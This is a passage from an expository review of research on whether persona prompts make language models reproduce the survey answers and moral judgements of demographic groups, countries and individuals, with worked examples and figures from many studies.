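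Models did better in *Llms, Virtual Users, and Bias* (2025), where, without any training data, they predicted survey answers only slightly less accurately than random forests, a statistical method that learns from real people's answers. Since training on the answers helped so little, the attributes may limit the accuracy of both methods. The gap isn't always small, though. The lookup table that Chen and colleagues built from World Values Survey answers beat their four models by a wide margin.

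Party personas produce a more convincing gain. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* also tested models whose prompts included the survey's overall result on the question, so that they only had to estimate how the party group differed from everyone else. The estimates of Qwen3.8-27B were then worth 20 interviews and those of Mistral-Small-24B were worth 14, compared with 11 for the overall result alone. The three smallest open models scored between 3 and 9, so they would have been more accurate if they had simply repeated the overall result. Models of moderate size have therefore learned something true about how parties differ, and a prompt can elicit it when they don't also have to estimate the national average.

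### Flattened, exaggerated and misplaced differences

A persona can move a model's answer in the right direction and still move it too little or too far. Suppose that three equally large age groups in Portugal differ in how far they accept divorce, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Under 35 | 35 to 64 | 65 and over | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real averages | 80 | 70 | 60 | |
| Survey average for every group | 70 | 70 | 70 | 6.7 |
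| Flattened | 72 | 70 | 68 | 5.3 |
| Exaggerated | 95 | 70 | 45 | 10 |
| Given to the wrong groups | 70 | 60 | 80 | 13.3 |

A model flattens the differences between groups when its answers for them differ less than the groups' real answers do, and exaggerates them when its answers differ more. The two errors need opposite corrections. They can also cancel out, so a model that flattens differences on half the questions and exaggerates them on the other half may produce group differences of about the right average size.

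Flattening alone costs surprisingly little accuracy. Suppose a model gets the overall average right and places each group at *k* times its real distance from that average. Its error for a group is then

> error = |k − 1| × (real distance of the group from the average)

When *k* is 0, every group gets the survey average. The model does better than that whenever *k* is between 0 and 2, so a model that only flattens differences between groups can't do worse than the survey average.

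Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, used persona prompts to get three leading models to answer survey questions for groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The questions came from ten recent surveys in the United States and Canada and covered seven topics, including values, politics and crime. The models' answers were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. They were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

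Given the arithmetic above, flattening can't be the whole explanation. The models must also misjudge the overall level of opinion, more than double some real differences, or assign differences to the wrong groups. Ratto found that models flattened or exaggerated group differences depending on the topic, and rarely identified which groups differ most. On some questions they erased real differences in people's access to services while exaggerating differences by education, sex and race.

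da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, measured the size and the placement of group differences separately. They divided World Values Survey respondents from five countries into as many as 687 groups by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. For every pair of groups, they calculated the distance between the two distributions of answers, once for the people and once for the model. Two figures summarise the comparison:

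> size ratio = median distance between groups in the model / median distance between groups in the survey
>
> structure = rank correlation between the model's distances and the survey's, over all pairs of groups

A size ratio below 1 means flattening, and one above 1 means exaggeration. Structure is close to 1 when pairs of groups that are far apart in the survey are also far apart in the model.

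The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Terra and six open-weight models with up to 31 billion parameters on questions about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. Across 164 combinations of model version, question and method of reading the answer, the median structure was 0.06. Giving every group the average answer was at least as accurate as the model in 157 of the 164. Of the 52 combinations that used models as released, without extra training on a country's survey data, 43 understated the differences between groups and nine exaggerated them. The structure exceeded 0.1 in only one of those nine. Larger differences between personas therefore did not indicate that the model had reproduced the real differences between groups.

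The structure figure probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. Dividing the respondents into hundreds of groups must leave many groups small, and chance variation in their answers would lower the correlation even for a perfect model. Of the four questions, only the one on ideology comes close to asking for a value judgement. But 13 of the 52 combinations concerned ideology, and in all 13 the models understated the differences between groups. By contrast, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. Method may explain part of the disagreement, since da Silva and colleagues note that the size ratio depends partly on whether one reads a model's probabilities or its written answers.

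On moral dilemmas, a single model can make both errors at once. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* compares pairs of opposite personas, such as a conservative and a progressive, with the corresponding groups of real visitors. It describes each group by nine preferences, such as the preference for sparing the young, each on a scale from −1 to 1. The distance between two groups is the square root of the summed squared differences between their preferences:

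| Groups compared | People | GPT-4o (May 2024) | GPT-3.5 (June 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older and younger | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Women and men | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Western and Eastern countries | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Conservative and progressive | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Less and more educated | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Not religious and very religious | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Higher and lower income | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

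GPT-4o understated the three contrasts on which people differ most and exaggerated the other four. Its conservative persona favoured saving people of high social status and its progressive persona favoured saving those of low status, whereas no group of real visitors reversed the general preference. Some of the political gap may arise because visitors placed themselves on a slider, many near the middle, while the prompt described "a conservative person". Even so, a fourfold exaggeration suggests that the model applied what it had learned about political argument to judgements that people's politics hardly affect.

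In the same experiment, with Western or Eastern nationalities in the prompt, all three models tested, including Llama 2, came closer to the people from those regions than their no-persona answers came to people in general. For GPT-3.5, the distance fell from 1.015 to 0.783 for Western personas and 0.694 for Eastern ones. This gain probably doesn't come from knowledge of the groups, because GPT-3.5's Western and Eastern personas were only 0.09 apart. Most of the improvement must come from an effect that any nationality in the prompt would have, such as a general move towards ordinary human choices.

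Studies agree less on which groups a persona helps. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared 23 open-weight models with 971 people who had rated texts for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness. For each text and group, they measured how much closer the model's distribution of ratings came to the group's when the prompt included the group's profile. Without a profile, the models matched White and college-educated raters best. Averaged over all groups, profiles barely changed the agreement of instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow requests), but they moved these models towards majority groups and away from minority groups. This pattern was strongest for offensiveness, where combining two attributes made it worse. It did not appear in versions of the models without instruction tuning, so that training may be a cause.

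One of their examples is a Reddit comment attacking politicians who tell women what to do with their bodies. Of four women who rated it, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one called it very offensive. Given a woman's profile, Llama 70B put 84 per cent of its probability on "not offensive at all". That was the women's most common answer, but the model left only 16 per cent for the other ratings, which half the women chose.

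Other studies do not show the same groups losing out. In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (2023), naming a rater's ethnicity helped GPT-3.5 predict how offensive Black raters would find a text, but had no effect on GPT-4. In the experiment by Taday Morocho and colleagues, respondents with the least education gained more than any other education group. Exact matches for them rose from 32.9 to 36.2 per cent with Llama-2-13B and from 33.7 to 36.1 per cent with Qwen3-4B, though the group had only 45 people.

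### Naming a country

Countries differ more than most demographic groups within them, so a national persona has more variation to reproduce. Early studies each used one prompting method. Tao and colleagues (2024) told GPT models to answer as an "average human being" in a given country and placed the answers on the Inglehart–Welzel map. AlKhamissi and colleagues simulated individual Egyptians and Americans. Wedgwood and colleagues compared several prompting methods on the same questions.

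Translating a question into a country's main language, without naming the country, moved Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly closer to people who speak that language and moved GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B slightly away from them. Telling the models to answer as someone from the country brought all four closer to people there. Asking them instead to forecast how people there would answer more than doubled GPT-5.4's gain but left Claude's unchanged. It raised Gemini's gain from 0.059 to 0.075 and Qwen's from 0.020 to 0.034.

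These gains are small compared with how much the answers changed. GPT-5.4's forecasts differed from its plain English answers by 0.261 on average, but were only 0.073 closer to the human answers. Much of the change overshot the human answers or went in the wrong direction.

The scoring also limits how large a gain can be. Each model gave one answer per question and setting, and the score compares it with the whole spread of answers in the country. On an ordered scale, the gap is the average distance between the model's answer and each respondent's:

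> gap = average of |model's answer − respondent's answer| / (number of options − 1)

No single answer can bring this gap to zero unless everyone in the country agrees, and the best possible answer is the median respondent's. Some of the 0.270 gap that remained after GPT-5.4's forecasts was therefore unavoidable. A model can also narrow the gap without knowing anything about the country, because replacing extreme answers with moderate ones everywhere will usually bring it closer to the median.

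The pattern across countries and topics is evidence that something else happened too. For three of the four models, forecasting helped most with Jordan. It also helped a good deal with Egypt, Kenya, Colombia, China and India. For Great Britain, Canada and the United States, GPT-5.4 improved by only 0.010 to 0.025, and Qwen got worse. The models' default answers are probably closer to public opinion in these English-speaking countries, so naming the country can improve them less and can easily shift them too far.

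Forecasting helped most clearly on questions about religion and science, where GPT-5.4 and Qwen both gained 0.187 and Gemini gained 0.175, more than twice each model's overall gain. GPT-5.4 also broadly reproduced how countries differ from the world average in religiosity, with the Arab countries well above it and China, Canada and Great Britain well below, which it couldn't have done by giving moderate answers everywhere. GPT-5.4 and Gemini also gained on work and economic fairness, and Qwen gained on gender equality.

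Trust in institutions was much harder to predict. GPT-5.4 portrayed Indians as far more trusting than they are and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report. It also portrayed Argentines and Colombians as more optimistic about science than the world average, when they are less so. Qwen's forecasts on trust and on democracy moved slightly away from the human answers. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models pick up widely visible differences between countries, such as how religious they are, more easily than differences that depend on knowledge of their institutions.

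Country also affects a model's judgement of how someone ought to behave more than age or gender does. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, scenarios in which a local custom conflicts with a personal preference. At a dinner in India, for instance, a guest can wait for the host or start while the food is hot. The models chose between following the custom and allowing the preference. Changing the countries in the scenario shifted their choices by 7.8 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for age and 0.7 per cent for gender.

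The country of the scenario was the main influence on the models' choices, and also on people's choices in a five-country study. But the models reproduced the division of opinion among people poorly, with a correlation of at most 0.24. People agreed with one another least when judging situations in their own country, perhaps because a custom looks less binding there than it does from abroad. The models allowed personal preferences more readily in Western and Latin American settings and enforced custom more in much of Asia and the Middle East, which may reflect stereotypes as much as knowledge.

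### Why forecasts come closer than role-play

In all 13 combinations of language and country, GPT-5.4 and Gemini did better when asked for a forecast than when asked to role-play. Qwen did better with forecasts in 11 combinations and Claude in seven. Both prompts name the same country and go to the same model, so the difference must come from how much of the model's knowledge each prompt brings out, not from how much nationality predicts or what the model learned in training. Role-play therefore understates what the model has learned about a country where forecasts do better. If forecasts fail too, as with trust in institutions, the model probably lacks the knowledge.

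A likely reason is that a model playing a Jordanian still gives partly the answers it would give without the role. Developers train models to give considered and inoffensive opinions, and an instruction to answer "as if you are from Jordan" may not override that training. Asking for a prediction makes the question one of fact, so the model's usual opinions are irrelevant. The prompt wording may have accidentally strengthened the contrast, because every prompt ended by telling an unsure model to choose the option "that best matches your view", which in a role-play could mean the character's view or the model's. Gemini's two scores also don't cover quite the same questions, because it gave usable answers to only 79 per cent of the forecasting questions, compared with 86 per cent in role-play.

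Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, found a related gap within a single persona. They told three open-weight models to respond as a typical member of a national population, then recorded the probabilities each model gave to the answer letters and the percentages it wrote when asked how the answers would divide. Across 66 countries and territories in the World Values Survey, the written percentages were closer to the human distributions, scoring between 0.843 and 0.875, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.765 to 0.804 for the letter probabilities. On 37 per cent of the questions, the two methods gave different most likely answers.

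But the written percentages were no better at identifying a country's most common answer. They did better because their spread was closer to that of people's answers, whereas letter probabilities concentrate on one or two options. A guess with the right spread can score well without any knowledge of the country. When OLMo-3.1-32B wrote percentages with no persona, Mongolia ranked second of the 66 in agreement with it, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly over the options, so a nearly flat guess fitted them well. This can't explain the forecasting gains that Wedgwood and colleagues measured, since their models gave single answers. It does affect studies that ask for whole distributions, such as *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026). In that study, asking directly for a group's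 distribution generally worked better than simulating its members one at a time. Predictions of average opinion were best for ideological moderates and got worse towards either extreme.

Asking a model to predict a person's judgement, instead of playing that person, doesn't make a weakly predictive attribute more useful. Beck and colleagues worded their prompts as predictions ("how would a person of gender 'Female'..."), as did the researchers who asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how offensive a White person would find a text. Neither study found a reliable gain. If age or ethnicity is only weakly related to a judgement, or the model has learned little about the relationship, asking for a prediction gives the model no more information to use.

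Successful forecasts also weaken the case that models given national personas are modelling values. A model can predict that a Jordanian will call God very important in their life from training text that describes Jordanians as religious, without working out what follows from a set of values. Such recall is good enough for someone who wants a national average, but it should help less on subjects that the training text barely covers.

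*DOCKET* (2026) tested models on public comments on proposed American regulations. Telling the models which group to speak for had very little effect, and they missed what that group wanted to comment on. They spread their points almost evenly over the provisions of a rule, while real commenters concentrated on a few. One explanation the paper gives is that models saw more realistic responses from these groups in training in survey-like settings than in the restrictive language of official comments.

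## Personality traits and detailed personal profiles

Demographic personas leave out nearly everything that distinguishes Teresa from other married 58-year-old bakery workers. Researchers have tried to fill this gap by describing the person's personality or by giving the model a long record of their life and opinions.

### Traits are not values

People who tend to feel and behave alike can still value different things. Suppose Teresa's neighbour Rui is as orderly, quiet and easily worried as she is, so they get the same scores on a Big Five questionnaire. But Teresa wants to keep up the customs of her family and religion, while Rui cares more about people running their own lives. On the scale from 0 to 100, she rates divorce 60 and he rates it 80. Teresa's sister Inês is untidy, loud and rarely worried, but she shares Teresa's attachment to custom and also rates divorce 60.

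A persona that contains only traits gives Teresa and Rui identical prompts, so any single answer will be wrong by at least 10 points on average across the pair. Yet the same kind of persona does distinguish Teresa from Inês, even though they agree about divorce. Psychologists have found links between traits and moral judgement, but traits bear on it only indirectly, much as age does.

### Writing and checking a trait persona

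The simplest trait persona is a sentence such as "You are orderly and easily worried". Others give a score for each trait, a percentile ranking the person against others, or the person's own answers to a personality questionnaire. The choice of format may matter little. Peng and colleagues tested digital twins that normally received a person's complete survey record, about 128,000 characters long, including all 44 answers to a Big Five inventory. The twins performed very similarly when given a summary a tenth as long that replaced those answers with trait scores and percentiles.

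Researchers usually check a trait persona by giving the model a personality questionnaire. An extravert persona, for example, passes if the model's answers add up to a high extraversion score. *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) cites several studies in which prompted models gave answers that fitted their assigned traits over repeated trials. This is a weak test because questionnaire items often closely paraphrase the trait descriptions, so a model told "you are talkative" can agree that it is talkative by repeating the prompt.

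A harder test is whether a model's answers correlate with one another as people's do. People who say they are tidy also tend to say they are reliable, and patterns like this led psychologists to group the items into five traits. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) describes earlier work in which answers from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did not group cleanly into the five traits, but GPT-4-Turbo's did. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) runs similar tests on digital twins, comparing how strongly each questionnaire item reflects its trait in the twins and in people.

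But a model could pass all of these checks for both Teresa and Rui and still be wrong about what either of them thinks of divorce, because the checks compare its answers with an assigned label or with the general structure of personality, not with a particular person's moral judgements. Ahn and colleagues made the same distinction in their review of 77 papers, where they did not count a match between a persona's answers and its assigned trait as evidence about individuals.

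### Explanations based on traits or values

Joshi, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Language Model Personas via Rationalization with Psychological Scaffolds*, used traits and values within a single method, which makes the two easier to compare. They started with a person's demographics and eight of the person's earlier answers, rewritten as statements such as "I am somewhat dissatisfied with my current job or career". A model then wrote an explanation of why this person might hold each view:

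> explanation = model(one earlier answer, the person's description, a psychological theory)
>
> new persona = demographics + eight earlier answers, each with its explanation

The paper calls the theory a scaffold. The scaffolds included the Big Five, Schwartz's basic values, the person's life experiences, and "primal world beliefs", such as whether the world is safe or enticing. For comparison, the model also wrote explanations without a theory. The model was then given the finished persona in a new prompt and predicted the person's answers to other questions.

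For the dissatisfied worker, GPT-4's Big Five explanation mentioned a wish for more social contact, frustrated conscientiousness and a neurotic tendency to dwell on problems. Its Schwartz explanation mentioned achievement and self-direction. Nobody had measured this person's traits or values, so GPT-4 invented both accounts to fit the same answer. Joshi and colleagues caution that such explanations are plausible but may not give the person's real reasons.

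They tested 750 people from OpinionQA on ten questions each, and 100 users of MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, on ten films each. The models were GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) and Mistral 7B, both now obsolete. The figures are percentages of exact matches, averaged over people:

| Persona | OpinionQA, GPT-4 | OpinionQA, Mistral | MovieLens, GPT-4 | MovieLens, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
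| None | 20.6 | 32.1 | 21.9 | 6.3 |
| Demographics | 45.7 | 33.0 | 35.3 | 22.9 |
| Demographics and eight answers | 49.6 | 42.2 | 34.8 | 21.2 |
| With free explanations | 53.7 | 47.0 | 24.8 | 22.4 |
| With life experiences | 54.1 | 47.6 | 30.5 | 22.4 |
| With Big Five explanations | 53.6 | 46.1 | 35.8 | 29.3 |
| With Schwartz explanations | 53.5 | 45.0 | 39.9 | 26.7 |
| With world-belief explanations | 54.4 | 45.5 | 38.0 | 30.5 |

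Without a persona, GPT-4 often replied that it had no personal opinions, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer. The rise in its score from 20.6 to 45.7 with a demographic persona is therefore not good evidence that it knows how demographic groups think. Adding demographics raised Mistral's score by less than one point on the same questions.

Adding explanations of any kind to a persona improved predictions on OpinionQA by 3 to 5 points. The type of explanation made almost no difference. With GPT-4, explanations based on traits, explanations based on values and free explanations scored within 0.3 points of one another. With Mistral, free explanations did slightly better than the other two.

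The results differed for films, where free explanations lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 10 points and explanations based on values raised it by 5. The order reversed for Mistral, which did better with traits than with values. Film ratings also reflect taste more than judgements of right and wrong, so the result provides little evidence about moral questions. Even OpinionQA mixes opinions with self-descriptions, such as whether the person is interested in visiting other countries.

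Joshi and colleagues also tested whether invented explanations work as well as real ones. They recruited 100 people to answer 30 OpinionQA questions and explain their first nine answers, then had GPT-4 predict the other 21. Its accuracy was 39.4 per cent with no explanations, 44.6 with invented Big Five explanations, 45.3 with invented Schwartz explanations and 48.5 with the participants' own explanations. The invented explanations therefore produced more than half of the gain from real ones. They contained no new information about anyone, so they must have changed how GPT-4 used the answers it already had. Length does not explain the gain, because longer explanations did not lead to more accurate predictions than shorter ones. A trait persona can thus improve predictions even if its traits are guesses, so an improvement is not evidence that those traits are correct.

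### Trait personas and moral judgements

Few researchers have compared trait personas with human value judgements directly. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) comes close. It tested how personas that differ in age, gender, country, political ideology or Big Five traits judge moral dilemmas. Ideology and personality had the strongest and most consistent effects. Agreeable personas gave the most weight to care, conscientious ones to authority and loyalty, and open ones to fairness. According to the paper, these patterns broadly resemble findings about people.

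But a model could produce the same patterns from textbook associations between traits and morals, without predicting anyone's judgement. The experiment can't rule this out because the personas did not correspond to particular people. The models' overall level of judgement also differed from people's. All except Qwen3-235B-A22B tended to blame the author of the dilemma more than people did.

*Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (2026) compares simulated managers with a human sample from 2015. Researchers had measured how strongly people in that sample care about moral foundations, which are basic concerns such as harm, fairness and authority, and had asked them whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save others. The paper calculates the correlations between these two sets of answers for the simulated managers and tests whether these differ from the human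 correlations. This is more demanding than checking the direction of an effect, though it compares the personas with the sample as a whole and not with the individuals in it.

A cleaner test would give a model only the measured personality traits of real people, then check whether its moral judgements match theirs more closely than when it is given personas based on the same people's values. No such test seems to exist. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which traits are one part of a much longer description.

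### What a two-hour interview adds

Longer descriptions are meant to help because the more a model knows about a person, the less it has to rely on what similar people usually think. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each of them for about two hours about their life story and their views on current issues. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, filled in a Big Five inventory and played economic games for real money. They repeated these tasks two weeks later. For each participant, a model received the interview transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and an instruction to imitate that person.

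The best-known result of this work, from its first version in 2024, is that the simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as people reproduced their own. This does not mean that 85 per cent of the answers matched. The figure is a ratio:

> normalised accuracy = share of answers the model matched / share the person repeated two weeks later

*Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes that personas based on demographics alone had reached about 70 per cent by this measure. The interview therefore seemed to add about 15 percentage points.

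Park and colleagues revised the work in 2026, using Claude Opus 5.5. They reported a baseline that many similar studies omit, which is how often the sample's most common answer to each question was right. The last column of this table uses it to calculate how far each persona moved from that baseline towards people's own consistency:

| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
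|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A prediction that ignores the individual already reaches a normalised accuracy of 75 per cent, which makes 85 per cent less impressive. But the interviews clearly beat that prediction, unlike the digital twins in Twin-2K-500, and the combined persona closed two-thirds of the gap. This is good evidence that a detailed persona can help a model predict individual answers, including those about politics, religion and family.

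The short self-descriptions are the closest thing in the experiment to a trait persona. Participants wrote a paragraph about their background, personality and demographic details. Using this paragraph as the persona was barely more accurate than always choosing the most common answer. A few personal sentences, even honest ones, may not cover most of the subjects in a survey.

Adding more of the same material brought diminishing gains. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 per cent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent, so a fifth of the interview provided about three-quarters of its advantage over demographics. A bullet-point summary scored 68.7 per cent, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from what people said rather than how they said it. Interviews worked better for questions about work, religion, class and well-being, while other survey answers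 worked better for attitudes.

Part of the interviews' advantage over demographics comes from answers that the model can find directly in the transcripts. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview questions, but people volunteer a great deal in two hours. The transcripts still state the answer to about one in ten of the scored items and give some basis for inferring about four in ten more. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that the model answers 60 per cent of the stated items correctly from demographics and 100 per cent from the interview. These items would account for 4 of the 9 points that interviews gained over demographics. The other 5 would have to come from inference, as when the model reads that someone is a full-time student and concludes that the person has no supervisor at work.

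Detail also made the simulated population more realistic. The spread of answers was 70 per cent of the human spread with demographic personas and 87 per cent with personas that included interviews and survey answers. With demographic personas, attitudes were also too strongly correlated with ideology. The average correlation was 0.57, compared with 0.38 for the richer personas and 0.26 among the human participants.

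When models were given only demographic personas and not told people's Big Five scores, they predicted those scores with an average error of 0.65 on a five-point scale, the same as giving everyone the sample average. Adding interviews and survey answers reduced the error to 0.47. For comparison, people's own scores differed by an average of 0.30 when they took the test twice. However, the richer personas were no better at predicting behaviour in the economic games.

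### The megastudy and the value of a longer record

The digital twins in Peng and colleagues' 19 studies also had detailed personas, but they did much worse. Of the more than 500 answers in each persona, 279 came from personality tests, 85 measured cognitive ability, 34 concerned economic preferences and only 14 were demographic. The twins' poor performance suggests that knowing a great deal about someone's personality is not enough to predict their answers to new questions.

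The table combines two analyses of GPT-4.1 (April 2025). The accuracy and correlation figures come from Peng and colleagues, who included nearly all of the 164 outcomes. The de-meaned R² comes from Ahn and colleagues, who used 133 items with ordered scales. It measures how well predictions match each person's distance from the average answer.

| Persona | Accuracy | Average correlation across people | De-meaned R² |
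|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 73.4 | 0.080 | 0.10% |
| Demographics only | 74.6 | 0.145 | 2.19% |
| Full record | 74.8 | 0.197 | 4.44% |
| Ridge regression on the same records | | | 9.00% |

The empty persona has a correlation above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers varied with the version.

The difference in accuracy between the full record, with its hundreds of extra answers, and demographics could easily be due to chance. The other two measures show that the record did help the model tell people apart, and its de-meaned R² was twice that of the demographic persona. But the gain is small. When the task is to pick which of two people gave the higher answer, it corresponds to a rise from about 55 to 57 correct choices in 100.

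Much of this gain came from a better estimate of whether a person tends to answer high or low on everything. Demographics recovered none of the variance that comes from this general tendency, while the full record recovered 1.55 percentage points. For responses to particular items, the full record recovered 4.31 points, compared with 3.11 for demographics. A shorter persona that summarised the psychological measures did no better than demographics on the item-specific part. This is discouraging for trait personas, because a model that predicts value judgements has to get particular questions right.

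On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed by an average of 0.132 from those of twins given only demographics, and by 0.252 from those of the real people. Peng and colleagues took this as a sign that the model relied heavily on the 14 demographic facts and made little use of the rest of each profile.

### What the regression can and cannot show

To find out how much the records could reveal, Ahn and colleagues used ridge regression, a statistical method that combines many facts about a person into a prediction and limits the weight on each fact to avoid fitting chance patterns. For each item, they fitted the regression to the records and answers of four-fifths of the participants, then predicted the answers of the rest. The regression scored 9.00 per cent, about twice as much as GPT-4.1 with the full record.

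The regression has an advantage over GPT-4.1 because it learns from other people's answers to the question it has to predict. For example, if anxious people in the sample object more often to a company using an algorithm to choose whom to hire, the regression can pick this up from their answers. GPT-4.1 is given none of those answers, so it has to infer from general knowledge whether anxiety is related to views on hiring algorithms. Like the item-mean baseline, the regression cannot be used for a survey that nobody has taken.

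Its score indicates that the records, as in Twin-2K-500, held more information than the model extracted. It is unknown how much of that information a model could use without seeing other people's answers. The difference was smaller in Park and colleagues' data, where a classifier that learned from other participants' answers matched 72.6 per cent of survey answers, compared with 69.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 with survey answers in the persona.

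### Why the two experiments differ

Park's and Peng's results differ partly because they use different measures. Predicting the most common answer can raise normalised accuracy, but not a correlation across people. The choice of measure can't fully explain the difference, though, because Park's richer personas also did much better than simply predicting the most common answer.

The choice of model probably doesn't explain the remaining difference. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1 in the megastudy, although nobody has published a comparison with Park's that runs the megastudy's personas on Claude Opus 5.5.

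A more likely reason is how closely the persona relates to the questions. Park and colleagues' participants talked about their families, work and opinions, then answered a survey about much the same areas of life. Peng and colleagues had records full of personality and reasoning tests but asked about new subjects, such as sharing particular articles or accepting online targeting. Their twins did relatively well on outcomes about personality and social understanding, which the record covered at length, and worse on political ones. This fits the Twin-2K-500 finding that personas help only with items related to what they contain.

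*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) can separate the effect of a profile's relevance from that of its length. It gives GPT 5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 one of three profiles: 34 background facts about a respondent, those facts plus a summary of the person's earlier answers, or the summary plus earlier answers chosen for their similarity to the new question. According to Ahn and colleagues, the paper advises the most caution when using digital personas to predict individuals.

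### Detailed twins as an opinion poll

*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that detailed digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, even though this is easier than predicting individuals' answers. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, compared surveys of the twins with its own high-quality polling. The twins' errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. According to *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, another chapter of the same report, the twins also made some answers look nearly universal. These results show that detail does not reliably prevent such errors, though not that the detail caused them.

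Evidence is mixed on whether detailed personas make accuracy more even across groups. In the megastudy, twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Park and colleagues found that rich personas narrowed some differences between groups. With demographics alone, accuracy differed by 7.9 points between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups. With interviews and survey answers, the gap fell to 5.2 points, the same as the gap in how consistently those groups repeated their own answers. But interviews alone widened the gap between racial groups by 1.8 points compared with demographics alone.

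### When richer personas become more alike

Adding detail might even make personas harder to tell apart. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, looked for this inside the models. As a model processes text, it represents it as long lists of numbers, and similar texts tend to produce similar lists. The researchers started with personas that gave only age and gender, then added education, decision style and background one at a time. Each persona answered the same questions about tastes and attitudes. They averaged the numbers from the model's final layer over these answers and calculated the distance between every pair of personas:

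> persona distance = average over all pairs of √[Σ (number for one persona − number for the other)²]

More detailed descriptions made the personas less distinct in three models. In Qwen-72B-Vision-Instruct, the distance between personas fell from 14.38 with age and gender to 5.90 with the richest descriptions. It also fell in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-90B-Vision-Instruct. Longer prompts and differences in wording did not fully explain the drop. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call it "persona manifold collapse" and suggest that the attributes interfere with one another.

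A smaller distance between personas is not necessarily a fault. A persona that gives only someone's age and gender can lead a model to produce a caricature, which a fuller description may correct. GPT-4o's conservative and progressive personas, for example, were four times as far apart on the Moral Machine dilemmas as real conservatives and progressives, so bringing them closer would have been an improvement. Whether personas are too similar depends on how much the people they describe differ, which distances inside a model don't measure.

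Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore also compared models' answers with people's. On the Moral Machine dilemmas, disagreement between pairs of groups simulated by Llama-3.2-90B correlated at about −0.30 with disagreement between the same groups of people, so the model tended to show more disagreement between groups that actually disagreed less. In marketing and user-behaviour tasks, predictions from personas with only age and gender were correct 61.8 per cent of the time. Predictions from detailed customer profiles were correct 52.7 per cent of the time when a model generated the profiles and 50.7 per cent when experts wrote them. These tasks did not involve moral judgement, but they show that extra description can make predictions worse.

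The detail in those customer profiles described a type of customer rather than a particular person. Park and colleagues took their detail from the people whose answers they wanted to predict, and it made the simulated answers more varied rather than less. An invented life story for Teresa gives a model more text to imitate but no more information about what she thinks of divorce.

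## Personas that state a person's values

A value persona tells the model what a person cares about, so the model doesn't have to infer it from the person's age or job. To write one, researchers turn a person's answers to a values questionnaire into text, infer the person's values from earlier judgements, or estimate a profile for a whole group.

### Where the description comes from

The current version of Schwartz's questionnaire has 57 short portraits, three for each of 19 values. One of the portraits listed in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) is "It is important to him/her to have a good time", which counts towards hedonism. Respondents answer on a six-point scale. *AI and My Values* (2026) scores the answers in the usual way:

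> score for a value = average of its three answers − average of all 57 answers

Suppose Teresa's three answers for tradition average 5.3 and all her answers average 4.1, which gives her a tradition score of 1.2. Rui's three answers also average 5.3, but he sees himself in almost every portrait, so his overall average is 5.0 and his tradition score is only 0.3. To put such scores into words, the full-profile prompt in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* lists scores above 1 under "Strongly prioritize" and scores between −0.5 and 0.5 under "Near average", so Teresa and Rui would get different personas even though their tradition answers have the same average.

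A model can infer a person's values from what they have said or decided and write them down, so the person doesn't have to fill in a questionnaire. *AI and My Values* used casual chats with a language model, and one about a visit to a rodeo suggested that the participant valued stimulation and tradition. These inferences are guesses, though. If Teresa disapproves of a neighbour's divorce, she may care about religious custom, the children or keeping promises, and that judgement alone isn't enough to tell which.

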